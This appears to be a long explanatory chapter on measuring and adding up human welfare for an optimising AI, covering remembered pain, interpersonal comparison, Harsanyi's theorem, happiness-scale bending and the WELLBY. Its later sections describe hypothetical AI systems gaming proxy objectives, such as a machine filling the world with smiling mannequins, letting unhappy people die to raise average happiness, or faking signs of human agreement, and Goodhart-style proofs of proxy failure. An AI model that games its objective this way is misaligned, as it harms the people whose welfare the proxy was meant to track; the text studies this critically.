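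Even very consistent records may mislead, as a log of Dana's evenings on the video app would. Adler and Decancq (2021), in *Well-Being Measurement*, defend preference-based measures as respecting autonomy, but they accept that some preferences are inconsistent or rest on false information. They propose to "launder" preferences first, replacing them with informed desires and perhaps removing sadistic wishes. They don't say exactly how to do this, and it would require more information than a record of what people bought.

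Software can also estimate people's welfare from what they write. A simple program counts words such as "happy" and "lonely". A more elaborate one is trained on posts and survey answers from the same people, then predicts the survey answers of people who have only written posts. Its score fits whichever account of welfare the survey fits. Scoring the same post twice gives the same result, so this repeatability is no evidence of accuracy. A better test is to compare scores for different samples of one person's writing from the same week. People write for an audience, however, and may sound cheerful to their employer and miserable to their friends on the same day.

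### Adding up experience over time

People's choices can fail to match their experience even when they are neither addicted nor misinformed about the world. *Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) describes a man with severe amnesia who has two toasters. One works normally and the other gives him an electric shock. He gasps at each shock but has forgotten it by the next morning, so he has no preference between the toasters. An economist who looked only at his choices would conclude that both were equally good for him. The paper distinguishes decision utility, which is the value that people's choices reveal, from experienced utility, which is the pleasure or pain they feel.

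They propose to measure experienced utility by recording how good or bad each moment feels (instant utility) and adding up the record over time to get total utility. If someone gives a rating every minute, the total is the sum of the ratings. If the record is continuous, the total is the area between the curve and the zero line. The economist Francis Edgeworth suggested the same calculation in 1881, when he imagined a machine that would continuously register a person's pleasure.

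They prove that totals of this kind rank experiences correctly if and only if three conditions hold:

- Adding a neutral period, neither pleasant nor unpleasant, leaves the total the same.
- Making any moment feel better never lowers the total.
- Replacing one part of an experience with a part that has a higher total always raises the total of the whole.

The condition about replacing parts is the easiest to doubt. A long walk may be better than an afternoon with a book after a morning at a computer, but worse after a morning of tennis. Kahneman and his co-authors reply that the parts are feelings, not activities, so the ratings already reflect that a walk feels worse after tennis. This reply works only if a person's ratings capture every effect of memory and anticipation. It also implies that the order of feelings never matters, so an improving life is no better than a worsening one with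 the same total.

The three conditions don't allow a researcher to add up the raw ratings. They guarantee only that there is some rescaling, one that keeps the order of the ratings and leaves zero at zero, whose results can be added. Compare one minute of pain at 8 with two minutes at 5. The raw totals are 8 and 10, so the two minutes seem worse. If the true strength of pain rises with the square of the rating, the totals are 64 and 50, and the single minute is worse. Adding raw ratings requires the steps on the scale to be equal, as on an interval scale. It also requires a person to use the scale in the same way throughout. (Whether one person's 7 equals another's is a further question.)

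Measuring pleasure by duration can supply some of the precision that Bentham lacked. In *Measuring the hedonimeter*, Skyrms and Narens (2019) quote a reviewer who complained in 1871 that nobody could say what it meant for the pleasure of a beefsteak to be to that of a glass of beer "as five to four". With duration as the measure, it means that four minutes of eating steak are as good for someone as five minutes of drinking beer, so each minute of steak is 5/4 as pleasant as each minute of beer. Skyrms and Narens show that this method fixes a natural zero, because an experience that lasts no time has no value, but that the size of the unit is still arbitrary. They admit that the method idealises human psychology considerably; few people could say whether four minutes of steak are as good as five minutes of beer or six.

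### Remembered pain

Most surveys ask about experiences that are already over, so the answers depend on memory. *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993) tested how well memory reflects the amount of pain in an experience. In one trial, each of 32 male students put one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In another, he did the same with the other hand but then kept it in for 30 seconds more while the experimenters gradually warmed the water to about 15°C. The warmer water was still unpleasant, but less so for most of the students. Half had the short trial first and half the long one. The students, who expected a third trial, then chose which of the first two to repeat.

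Of the 32 students, 22 chose the long trial, even though it contained all the pain of the short one plus another half-minute of pain. During the trials, the students had used a dial to rate their discomfort from 0 to 14. Among the 21 whose discomfort fell by at least two points in the extra half-minute, 17 chose the long trial, compared with 5 of the other 11. A second group of 37 students had no dial to draw their attention to the changes, and 24 of them still chose the long trial.

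On average, the students judged correctly that the long trial had lasted longer, but this had little effect on their choices. Kahneman and his colleagues explain the result by what became known as the peak-end rule. People judge a past experience roughly by the average of how it felt at its most intense moment and at its end, and largely ignore how long it lasted.

The difference from total utility is clear in two invented episodes, with pain rated once a minute.

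| Pain in each minute | Total | Worst moment | Last moment | Average of worst and last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 8 | 15 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 7, 8, 4 | 19 | 8 | 4 | 6 |

The longer episode is worse by total pain, at 19 against 15, but better by the peak-end rule, at 6 against 8. This conflict doesn't depend on the pain scale having equal steps. The longer episode contains the whole shorter episode plus another minute of pain, so its total stays higher under any rescaling that keeps the order and the zero. A system trying to minimise remembered pain would add the third minute, while one trying to minimise total pain would stop after two.

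In *Back to Bentham?*, Kahneman and colleagues describe a study in which people having a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible tube, rated their pain every 60 seconds. Their later judgements of the whole procedure had a correlation of 0.67 with the average of their worst and last ratings, but only 0.03 with the procedure's length, although length varied a great deal around an average of 23 minutes. In a later trial with 682 patients, doctors left the tube in place for about an extra minute for a randomly chosen half. These patients remembered the procedure as less unpleasant than the others did.

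The extra minute may not have been bad for them. A patient with a better memory of the examination may be more willing to come back for another, which could save his life, and a bad memory may trouble him for years, long after the extra minute is over. A full account of total utility would also include these later benefits. The students gained no such benefits, and Kahneman and his colleagues regard their choice as a mistake. When people in other experiments saw the two patterns of pain side by side, they almost always chose the one with less pain.

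These experiments involved short, passive experiences that were uniformly pleasant or unpleasant, and Kahneman and his colleagues don't claim that people always ignore duration. The peak-end rule may not hold for memories of a marriage or a career. For short episodes, the 1997 paper suggests correcting for neglect of duration by asking people separately how long the experience lasted and how it felt on average, then multiplying the two. Day reconstruction works in much the same way.

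### Testing an instrument

An instrument is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Reliability is necessary for validity but isn't enough. The Happier Lives Institute gives the example of trying to measure a person's height with bathroom scales, which give consistent readings but don't measure height. Since nobody can observe another person's welfare directly, researchers check an instrument against what they already believe about welfare.

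Researchers first check whether the questions make sense to the people answering them. In surveys with more than 400,000 responses, people skipped questions about life satisfaction and feelings about as often as questions about their education or marital status, which suggests that they understood what was being asked. Researchers then compare the answers with other signs of well-being. People who report high satisfaction and happiness smile more, and their friends rate them as happier. In a Finnish study, low life satisfaction predicted suicide 20 years later. Finally, researchers check whether scores change when they should. Life satisfaction falls sharply when people lose their jobs or their spouses. It starts to fall before a divorce but hardly falls before a spouse's death.

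These checks would expose a plainly broken instrument, but they are much less useful for choosing between two good ones, because measures of life satisfaction and daily feelings both pass. Agreement between instruments can also mislead when they share a fault. In the colonoscopy study, doctors' ratings of patients' discomfort correlated strongly with the patients' own (0.67), but doctors and patients both ignored the length of the procedure.

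A designer can therefore check an instrument for signs that it is unfit for a system that will try to raise its score. Repeated answers from the same people may differ by more than the effect the system is meant to detect. The score may change with the wording or order of the questions, or stay the same after a bereavement. The instrument may be wrong for the people it is used on, as a question about one's life as a whole would be for a two-year-old. The designer should also try to construct cases in which a person is clearly worse off but the score is higher. The extra minute of pain is such a case for remembered pain, and a system that searches many options may find others the designer hasn't thought of.

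## Comparing and adding welfare across people

To choose between programmes A and B, a system has to weigh Ann's gain of two points against Ben's two and Cy's one. This requires an interpersonal comparison, a claim that one person's welfare, or gain in welfare, is larger than another's. For much of the twentieth century, most economists thought science could not support such claims.

### Robbins's objection

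The economist Lionel Robbins gave the classic argument against comparing people's satisfaction in 1932. He wrote that nobody can test whether one man is more satisfied than another, because a blood test wouldn't measure satisfaction and neither man can discover what is going on in the other's mind by looking into his own. According to the Happier Lives Institute's *The comparability of subjective scales*, economists came to associate utility with preferences instead of happiness and effectively gave up comparing people's feelings. Their interest began to return in the 1970s.

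Someone who accepts the objection can still say that an outcome is better if somebody gains and nobody loses, a test named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. Both programmes are better than doing nothing by this test. But Ann does better under A while Ben and Cy do better under B, so the test can't rank the two programmes the system has to choose between.

Robbins's standard is very strict. It would rule out the comparison a nurse makes when she gives her only dose of morphine to a patient with a crushed leg rather than one with a bruised thumb, even though the patients' injuries and behaviour are good evidence that she is right. It would also rule out many comparisons within one life, since nobody can feel last year's toothache next to today's. However, the nurse needs only a rough comparison. The two programmes are close, so choosing between them takes more precision than looking at people's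 faces can provide. B produces the larger total gain if one of Ann's points is worth less than one and a half of the others' points, and A does if it is worth more.

Comparing people's levels of welfare is also different from comparing their gains. Someone may be confident that Ann is worse off than Cy without knowing whether her move from 2 to 4 is a bigger improvement than his move from 8 to 9. Some ways of ranking outcomes require comparing only levels, but adding welfare across people requires comparing gains.

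### Putting people on one scale

The simplest reply to Robbins is to ask everyone the same question and take the answers at face value. The labels at the ends of a life satisfaction scale are the same for everybody, and people who want to be understood have a reason to use the numbers as others do. Some people will still give lower or higher scores than others who are equally satisfied. If these differences are unrelated to what a researcher is studying, they largely cancel out in the averages of large groups. They don't cancel out if, for example, people in one country avoid the top of the scale, and a group of three like Ann, Ben and Cy is too small for averaging to help much.

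Researchers can detect such differences with vignettes, which are short descriptions of imaginary people whom everyone in the survey rates on the same scale they use for themselves. Suppose Eva rates her own life 4 and Finn rates his 5, so Finn seems better off. Both then read about Maria, who has a steady job and close friends but constant back pain. Eva rates Maria's life 3 and Finn rates it 6. Eva therefore thinks she is doing better than Maria, while Finn thinks he is doing worse, so Eva now seems better off than Finn.

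The correction assumes that Eva and Finn picture the same life when they read about Maria, and that each judges Maria by the standard they apply to themselves. If Finn has never had a bad back, he may imagine a milder pain than Eva does. People may also judge strangers more generously than themselves. One vignette shows only who is above or below Maria. Adding more vignettes gives more reference points, but the researcher still has to find out how far apart those points are.

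Another method rescales every person's numbers to the same range, with 0 for the worst option available to them, 1 for the best, and the other options in proportion. This stops anyone from gaining influence by using extreme numbers, but it also erases real differences in how much people have at stake. Ann's two points and Cy's one would both become a full unit even if Ann were choosing between agony and health and Cy between two flavours of ice cream.

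The result can also depend on options that nobody would choose. With only A and B available, rescaling gives A a total of 1 and B a total of 2. Suppose a third programme, C, is added, which would leave Ann at 3, Ben at 1 and Cy at 4. Ben's numbers now run from 1 to 7, so A scores (5 − 1) ÷ (7 − 1), or about 0.67, for him. Cy's run from 4 to 9, so A scores (8 − 4) ÷ (9 − 4) = 0.8 for him. Ann's range hasn't changed, so A still scores 1 for her. A's total is now 1 + 0.67 + 0.8, or about 2.47, while B's is still 2, so adding C switches the system's choice from B to A. A designer can avoid this by fixing 0 and 1 at the worst and best lives a person could have, but then has to assume that the distance between them is the same for everyone.

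### Building comparisons from preferences

The legal scholar Matthew Adler has developed a more systematic method that starts from people's preferences. Adler and Decancq base it on what they call the Same History Principle, under which two people are equally well off if they have the same preferences and the same attributes, such as income, health and length of life. This is hard to deny on a preference account of welfare, because the two people are alike in everything that matters on that account.

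The principle also covers gains and losses. Suppose that losing her job would be worse for Stacey than losing her garden, and that Thom's life and preferences match hers exactly, both with the garden and without it. Then losing her job would be worse for Stacey than losing his garden would be for Thom. So anyone who accepts comparisons between one person's gains and losses must also accept some comparisons between people.

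But most people have different preferences, and the principle alone isn't enough to compare them. One solution is to convert each person's situation into a standard kind of situation that the person considers equally good. If a woman with a bad back and an income of £30,000 thinks her life is as good as it would be with a healthy back and £22,000, she counts as equally well off as a healthy person on £22,000. Researchers have used this approach in many studies. Adler and Decancq stress that choosing the standard, here a healthy back, is a value judgement.

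Adler's own version uses people's choices between gambles, like the standard gamble in health economics. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory turns these choices into utility numbers, but multiplying all of a person's numbers by a positive constant, or adding a constant to them all, gives numbers that fit the same choices equally well. We therefore can't tell from the choices alone which of two people is better off. Adler and Decancq give the example of two people whose utilities for three possible lives are 1, 3 and 5 for the first and 1, 5 and 4 for the second. Multiplying the first person's numbers by 50 makes her utility far higher than the second person's in every life, while adding 10 to the second person's numbers instead makes his higher in every life.

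Adler proposes to measure welfare on a scale set by two lives, a "high" life that scores 1 and a "low" life that scores 0. Each is chosen so that everyone living it is equally well off, whatever their preferences. If Ann thinks a middling life is as good as a 70 per cent chance of the high life and a 30 per cent chance of the low one, it scores 0.7 for her. If Ben thinks the same life is only as good as a 40 per cent chance of the high life and a 60 per cent chance of the low one, it scores 0.4 for him.

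This method gives exact numbers, but the designer makes an interpersonal comparison by choosing the two lives. Critics also object to the use of gambles. Ann and Ben might rank all possible lives in the same order and differ only in how willing they are to take risks. The method then implies that one of them is better off than the other even when both have the middling life for certain, which seems odd.

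### Harsanyi's theorem

Adler's method builds on the work of the economist John Harsanyi, who in 1955 published a theorem that many people regard as the best formal argument for adding up welfare. It has three premises:

- Each person's preferences between risky prospects satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions.
- The social ranking of those prospects satisfies the same conditions.
- If everyone is indifferent between two prospects, the social ranking treats them as equally good, and if some people prefer one and nobody prefers the other, it ranks the preferred one higher.

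The social ranking must therefore order prospects by a weighted sum of people's utilities, W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ, with every weight positive. The unanimity premise implies that the social score depends only on the individual utilities. The same rule for chance applies to every score, individual or social, so a fifty-fifty mixture of two prospects must score halfway between them. Only a weighted sum meets this condition for every mixture.

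The theorem is a problem for anyone who prefers another rule. Suppose two people face a choice between a certain outcome, in which each has a utility of 4, and a coin toss that gives one of them 10 and the other 1. Each has an expected utility of 5.5 from the toss, so both prefer it. A system that judges each outcome only by the utility of the worst-off person would reject the toss, because somebody is sure to end up at 1. Defenders of such a system can reply that the two people's preferences reflect their ignorance of who will lose. They may think that the certainty of someone doing badly matters more than the unanimous preference. This reply is reasonable, but it means rejecting Harsanyi's third premise.

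The theorem also doesn't determine the weights. If someone multiplies Ann's utilities by 10 and divides her weight by 10, every ranking stays the same. To give people equal weight, a designer first needs to know that their utilities are on a common scale, which is the problem Robbins raised.

Amartya Sen raised a different objection in the 1970s. Harsanyi's utilities are numbers that represent choices between gambles, and the theorem doesn't show that they measure welfare. Suppose Ann's welfare would be 0, 25 or 100 in three possible lives, and that she is cautious enough to be indifferent between the middle life and a coin toss between the other two. Her utilities could then be 0, 5 and 10, the square roots of her welfare. If everyone is like Ann, a system that maximises the sum of these utilities is maximising the sum of the square roots of people's welfare rather than their total welfare.

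Adler and Decancq close this gap with a further assumption, named after the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli. It requires neutrality towards risk in welfare, so that a sure level of welfare is as good as an even chance of ending up the same amount above or below it. On that assumption, Ann's middle life must be halfway between the other two, and the figure of 25 was wrong. They find the assumption intuitively plausible, but someone can coherently want to avoid risks to her own welfare, and then her utility and her welfare differ. Sen's objection therefore succeeds against the theorem on its own, because Harsanyi's premises support adding something up, but another premise is needed to show that it is welfare.

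### Bending the happiness scale

Even if everyone used a survey scale in the same way, its steps might be unequal, like those of the Mohs scale of mineral hardness. Respacing the steps without changing their order can then alter how the averages of two groups compare.

If one group has a smaller share of people than another at or below every level of happiness, with ties allowed at some levels, its average is higher however the levels are spaced. Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, argue that the conditions for a secure ranking of two groups are so strong that real data are unlikely ever to meet them. Survey answers come in categories such as "very happy" and "not too happy", and each category covers a range of feelings that the researcher can't see. In large samples, the estimated distributions of those feelings almost always cross, so that one group has more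 people below some levels and fewer below others. Spacing the levels differently can then reverse which group has the higher average.

Researchers often assume that feelings follow a bell-shaped normal curve. If one group has an average of 1 and a variance of 1, and another has an average of 0.8 and a variance of 2, the first group seems happier. But replacing every level of feeling x with eˣ keeps everybody in the same order while stretching the upper part of the scale. For a normal curve with average m and variance v, the new average is e^(m + v/2), which is about 4.5 for the first group and 6.0 for the second. Both scales predict exactly the same survey answers, but they rank the groups' average happiness in opposite orders.

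Bond and Lang reported in an earlier version of the paper that this choice determines whether there is an Easterlin paradox, the claim that countries don't become happier as they grow richer although richer people within them are happier. It also determines whether a US programme that helped poor families move to better neighbourhoods made them happier. In a later appendix, they re-examined nine well-known findings, including those on marriage, children, disability and unemployment, and concluded that none could be supported without assumptions about how happiness is distributed. *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales* reports that their tests consistently rejected the assumption that different people turn feelings into answers in the same way. This is evidence against treating a point on the scale as equal for everyone, although with large samples a test can detect differences too small to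 matter.

The argument shows that a reversal is possible, but not that it is likely. Researchers don't have to take every possible nonlinearity in the scale seriously. In *How threatening are transformations of happiness scales to subjective wellbeing research?*, Kaiser and Vendrik (2021) argue from the economic and psychological literature that people use these scales in a roughly linear way. Using German survey data, they found that reversals were impossible or implausible for a wide range of demographic variables.

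In *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025) ran a larger test. They first ran an experiment on how people interpret survey scales and found that people treat the steps between points as only mildly unequal. They then recalculated more than 30,000 estimates from over 80 economics papers, assuming departures from equal steps of that size. The direction of the effects was remarkably robust, but statistical significance and the relative sizes of effects became unreliable even when the departures were modest. In a June 2026 revision, they increased the number of estimates to over 40,000 and again found that scale use was only mildly non-linear.

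This answers much of Bond and Lang's challenge, but it helps researchers more than designers of optimisers. A researcher often wants to know only whether unemployment makes people less satisfied, and mild bending of the satisfaction scale rarely changes the answer. A system with a fixed budget has to compare the sizes of different benefits, and Kaiser and Lepinteur found these relative sizes to be fragile in the 2025 version of their paper.

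### Four rules for two programmes

To choose between outcomes, the system needs a social welfare function, a rule that turns the welfare numbers of many people into one ranking of outcomes. RLHF on the pooled ratings of many people also contains such a rule, though it is often unstated. A utilitarian function adds up everyone's welfare. A maximin function ranks outcomes by the welfare of the worst-off person. A prioritarian function also adds up welfare, but first transforms each person's welfare number so that a gain counts for more the worse off the recipient is. This transformation is often a natural logarithm, because it rises quickly at first and then more slowly.

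Programme A leaves Ann, Ben and Cy at welfare levels of 4, 5 and 8, and programme B leaves them at 2, 7 and 9.

| Rule | Programme A | Programme B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 4 + 5 + 8 = 17 | 2 + 7 + 9 = 18 | B |
| Worst-off person | 4 | 2 | A |
| Sum of natural logs | 1.39 + 1.61 + 2.08 = 5.08 | 0.69 + 1.95 + 2.20 = 4.84 | A |
| Each person rescaled from 0 to 1, then summed | 1 + 0 + 0 = 1 | 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 | B |

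The sum favours B because three points are more than two, no matter who gets them. Many people dislike this because B does nothing for the person in most need. A utilitarian can reply that Ben's two points are as real an improvement as Ann's, and that the calculation already accounts for Ann's low score if help does more good for people who are badly off.

Maximin needs the least information. It requires comparable levels but not comparable gains, so its choice doesn't change if the scale is relabelled in the same way for everyone and the order is kept. Bond and Lang's argument therefore doesn't affect it here, as long as all three people use the scale in the same way. Its weakness is that it ignores everyone except the worst-off person. If B left Ann at 3.9 and raised Ben and Cy to 10, maximin would still choose A, so Ann would gain a tenth of a point and the others would forgo seven points.

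Rescaling picks B, as the sum does, but for a worse reason. With two options, rescaling amounts to a majority vote, so it would still pick B if Ben and Cy each gained only a hundredth of a point.

The logarithmic rule avoids maximin's extreme result, but its ranking depends on where the scale's zero is, which the sum's ranking does not. Adding 5 to everybody's score never changes which total is larger, but it can change which sum of logs is larger. Ranking options by the sum of logs is the same as ranking them by the product of the scores. On the original scale, A scores 4 × 5 × 8 = 160 and B scores 2 × 7 × 9 = 126. If the scale ran from 5 to 15 instead, A would score 9 × 10 × 13 = 1,170 and B would score 7 × 12 × 14 = 1,176, so the system would switch to B. The designer therefore needs a reason for putting zero at a particular level of welfare, and "not at all satisfied" may not be the right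 level. The logarithm of 0 is also minus infinity, so an option that left one person at 0 would count as infinitely bad, whatever it did for everyone else.

### Two readings of the logarithm

A designer might use logarithms for either of two reasons. The first is that the steps on the survey scale are unequal, so that Ann's move from 2 to 4 is a larger improvement than Ben's from 5 to 7. If a person's true welfare is the logarithm of their answer, Ann gains 0.69 under A, while Ben and Cy together gain 0.34 + 0.12 = 0.46 under B. The rule is then utilitarian, and it favors A because A produces more welfare. The second reason is moral. Even if the steps are equal and B produces more welfare, the designer may think Ann's gain deserves more weight because she is worse off.

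The two readings give the same score to every possible set of answers, so no survey of Ann, Ben and Cy's satisfaction can show which is right. But they differ about what is good for one person. Suppose Ann alone can have either a life at 4.5 for certain or a coin toss between a life at 2 and a life at 8. The toss averages 5 in raw points, but its average logarithm is 1.39, compared with 1.50 for the certain option. The certain option therefore gives Ann more expected welfare if the logarithm corrects the scale, while the toss gives her more if the logarithm expresses priority for people who are worse off. Ann's choice would not quite settle which reading is right, because she might choose the certain option out of caution, as in Sen's objection.

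Outside evidence can help with the claim about the scale. On a logarithmic scale, the step from 1 to 2 is more than six times as large as the step from 9 to 10, which is hard to reconcile with Kaiser and Lepinteur's finding that scale use is only mildly non-linear. A gentler correction may not be enough to change the choice. If welfare is the square root of the answer, the totals are 7.064 for A and 7.060 for B, almost a tie, and with any noticeably milder bend of this kind B comes out ahead. So a designer who chooses A in this case probably can't justify it by correcting the scale alone. The justification has to include a moral view about priority, or evidence that Ann's points are worth more than other people's. (Whether most people would find A fairer is a question about their sense of fairness, not about their welfare.)

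### The WELLBY

British officials' standard unit for adding up life satisfaction is the wellbeing-adjusted life year, or WELLBY. One WELLBY is a change of one point on the 0 to 10 life satisfaction scale for one person for one year. What Works Wellbeing's *Wellbeing in policy* (2020) sets out the classical utilitarian sum behind it, in which every person counts equally and every point on the scale is equally valuable.

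HM Treasury's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal* (2021) sets the official value of one WELLBY at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range from £10,000 to £16,000. In a background paper, HM Treasury explains that the lower figure fits the value it already placed on a QALY, while the upper one comes from research on what people would pay for greater life satisfaction. The Centre for Economic Performance at the London School of Economics, where researchers developed the WELLBY, gives its value as £15,920 in 2024 prices.

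If a trial shows that a policy raises participants' life satisfaction by 0.2 points for two years, the benefit to each is worth £2,600 a year (0.2 × £13,000). An effect that lasts six months counts for half as much as one that lasts a year. Compared with doing nothing, programme A would produce two WELLBYs a year, worth £26,000, and programme B would produce three, worth £39,000. The price of £13,000 per WELLBY doesn't affect the choice between them, but it lets officials compare either programme's benefit with its cost or with other benefits, such as shorter journeys.

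The 2021 guidance is still in force. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the main manual for judging public spending, defines the WELLBY and refers readers to that guidance for its value. In June 2026, an MP asked whether the Treasury would update the guidance. The Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, cited the 2021 version and did not announce a new one, according to Hansard, the official record of Parliament (*Green Book Wellbeing Guidance*, 2026). The World Wellbeing Movement's *Wellbeing and the Budget*, a campaign group's briefing from October 2026, criticises departments for using the guidance in a limited and inconsistent way.

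The Treasury acknowledges that the studies of wellbeing effects behind these calculations typically assume that a move from 3 to 4 is worth as much as one from 7 to 8, and that a point means the same for everybody. Bond and Lang attack the first assumption, which Kaiser and Lepinteur partly defend. Robbins thought nobody could test the second.

For benefits in money, by contrast, the Green Book allows officials to give more weight to poorer people. The weight for a group is the national median income divided by the group's median income, raised to the power 1.3. A group with half the national median income has a weight of 2 to the power 1.3, or about 2.46, so an extra £1,000 for its members counts as about £2,460. The Treasury justifies this by arguing that an extra pound does more for someone who has fewer of them, and 1.3 is an estimate of how quickly that benefit declines. The weights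 adjust pounds so that they better reflect welfare. Life satisfaction points are supposed to measure welfare already, so the same argument gives Ann's points no extra weight. A designer who wants to favour her because her life is going badly has to add that priority separately.

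## Writing the measure down as an objective to maximise

A designer who has a measure of welfare and a rule for adding it up could program both into a machine. One early program did this for Bentham's calculus but left most of the difficulties to the user.

### Jeremy

*An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes Jeremy, a program that applies hedonistic act utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one likely to produce the most net pleasure, counting everyone affected equally. The user lists the possible actions and the people each would affect. For each person, the user picks one of five levels of pleasure, which the program scores from 2 ("very pleasurable") to −2 ("very displeasurable"), and one of three levels of likelihood, which it scores as 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. Jeremy multiplies the two scores for each person, adds up the results for each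 action, and recommends the action with the highest total.

Suppose a woman is deciding whether to take her father on a boat trip or out to lunch. He might love the boat trip, which scores 2 × 0.5 = 1, but she would almost certainly feel a little seasick, which scores −1 × 0.8 = −0.8, so the total is 0.2. He would very likely enjoy lunch somewhat, and she doesn't mind either way, so lunch scores 0.8 and is the better choice.

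Jeremy had no separate input for how long a pleasure would last. The full formula multiplies intensity, duration and probability. If the father's pleasure in the boat trip would last three days and all the other feelings one day, the trip would score 2 × 3 × 0.5 − 0.8 = 2.2, and Jeremy's advice would be wrong under the theory it implements.

Anderson and colleagues thought an ideal version of Jeremy could follow the theory better than people do, because it would do the arithmetic exactly, show no favouritism and consider every possible action. They also gave the standard objection that the theory could permit killing one person to save five, and went on to build programs that weigh several duties. Jeremy itself was harmless because it only did sums with options and estimates that a person supplied, and it could not affect either. A machine that acts on its own also needs a source for the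 estimates.

### Happy faces

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2001) proposed that simple machines first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. Designers would then build what these machines had learned into far more intelligent machines as their basic values, so that human happiness would reinforce whatever behaviour had led to it.

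Hibbard warned against reducing these values to a single number such as average happiness, because a machine could raise the average by letting unhappy people die. If Ann, Ben and Cy have happiness scores of 2, 5 and 8, their average is 5, but it rises to 6.5 if Ann dies. His model was a mother who values each of her children and puts her energy where it is needed.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, objected in 2003 that a drug could satisfy this objective, and so could vast numbers of tiny mannequins with happy expressions. The machine would seem to work well until it could replace people with mannequins. In *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, an email to the same mailing list, Hibbard (2003) replied that an intelligent machine would develop a model of the world that equated happiness with things like family, friends, freedom and meaningful work. He said he valued the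 sound of happiness in his wife's voice, yet had never thought of drugging her or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

This reply confuses what a machine knows with what it maximises. A machine may know that mannequins feel nothing, but if its score counts happy faces, knowing this doesn't lower the score. Hibbard cares about his wife as well as the sound of her voice, but the machine he proposes would have only the values its designers gave it, unless it somehow acquired others as it learned.

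Yudkowsky later asked whether such a machine might fill the galaxy with tiny smiley faces. Hibbard (2006), in *Re: Two draft papers*, answered that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than any human, which smiley faces would not fool. This answer is better because it concerns the score itself. He also pointed to a newer design from 2004, in which the machine would keep learning to recognise people and their happiness, reinforced by the agreement of the people it currently recognised.

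Yudkowsky replied that many different rules fit the same training examples. If every smile in the training photographs belongs to a living person, the rules "an upturned mouth" and "an upturned mouth on a living person" fit the photographs equally well. Nobody can tell from the photographs which rule the machine has learned, and the difference matters only once the machine can make mouths. The newer design has a similar weakness, since a machine could also manufacture signs of agreement.

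Modern systems give Hibbard some support. Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that language models absorb human values as well as knowledge from the text people write. Such a system could reject most mannequins. But a recogniser that classifies nearly everything correctly can still misclassify the few cases that an optimiser searches for.

The drug example is a weaker objection than the mannequin example, because mannequins have no welfare on any theory of welfare. If the drug gave people real and lasting pleasure, a hedonist would have no more reason to object to it than to Nozick's experience machine.

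### Ten hours and a missing term

Maximising happy faces is an extreme case of Goodhart's law, which concerns proxies that become targets. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) traces the law to a remark the economist Charles Goodhart made about monetary policy in 1975. Heylighen's examples include teachers who prepare pupils for the test at the expense of understanding, and researchers who publish their work in fragments because their employers count papers.

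A proxy can go wrong in this way even if it measures something good perfectly. Suppose someone spends x of her ten free hours a week on an app and y with friends. Her welfare is √x + √y, so both activities are good for her, but each extra hour of either adds less than the one before. The app's designers can measure only her benefit from the app, so they maximise √x.

| Hours on the app (x) | Hours with friends (y) | Proxy, √x | Welfare, √x + √y |
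|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 1.41 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.83 | 4.24 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

Between two and five hours, the proxy and her welfare rise together, so a designer who tested the app in this range would conclude that the proxy worked. After five hours her welfare falls, and at eight it is back where it started. The last two hours lower her welfare by 1.08 points and raise the proxy by 0.33.

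In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a general version of this result. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, and a robot maximises a proxy that includes only some of them. More of any attribute is better for the person, but the attributes compete for limited resources, and each has a lowest possible level. The robot keeps raising the proxy until it cannot raise it further.

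They prove that if the robot settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest level. If one were any higher, the robot could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to raise the proxy, so it would not have settled. In the example, this is why the hours with friends fall to zero.

Driving an attribute to its lowest level need not be disastrous. The woman, for example, still has a welfare of 3.16. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's other main theorem gives the condition under which the damage has no limit. The condition is that, for every level of welfare, each attribute has finite upper and lower limits among the feasible states at least that good. Maximising any incomplete proxy then eventually pushes welfare below any given level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

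Roughly, this means that gains in one attribute can't make up for unlimited losses in another. With natural logarithms in place of the square roots, an even split gives a welfare of 3.22, but leaving a thousandth of an hour for friends gives about −4.6, and welfare keeps falling as y approaches zero. If every hour were instead worth one point, welfare would be x + y = 10 for any split, and maximising x would do no harm.

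Their illustration is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community. Overall utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. With all four at 5, utility is 20. If the designers' proxy includes only revenue and engagement, and the other two fall to zero, those two can each reach about 7.1, for a total of 14.1. In the simulation, utility rose at first, then levelled off and fell, and it ended below its starting point whichever two attributes the proxy included.

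The theorems assume that the proxy stays fixed and that the robot never stops maximising it. An app in its first year may still be in the range where everyone gains, and its owners can change the formula. The results are a reason to expect trouble later and to distrust early tests that go well.

### When a proxy survives pressure

A measure that omits nothing can still mislead an optimiser if it contains error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study the discrepancy between a measure and the true goal as a system selects options with higher and higher scores. They find that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy, which describes how common extreme errors are. Heights have a light tail, because nobody is ten times as tall as average, while fortunes have a heavy tail, because some people are thousands of times richer than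 average. An extraordinary score can come from real quality or from error, and if error has the heavier tail, it is the more likely explanation.

Majka and El-Mhamdi distinguish four outcomes of pushing a measure ever higher:

- No Goodhart effect: the measure stays correlated with the goal, which rises to its maximum.
- Benign: the correlation fades to zero, but the goal still rises to its maximum.
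- Weak: the goal stays below some level short of its maximum.
- Strong: the goal falls to its minimum.

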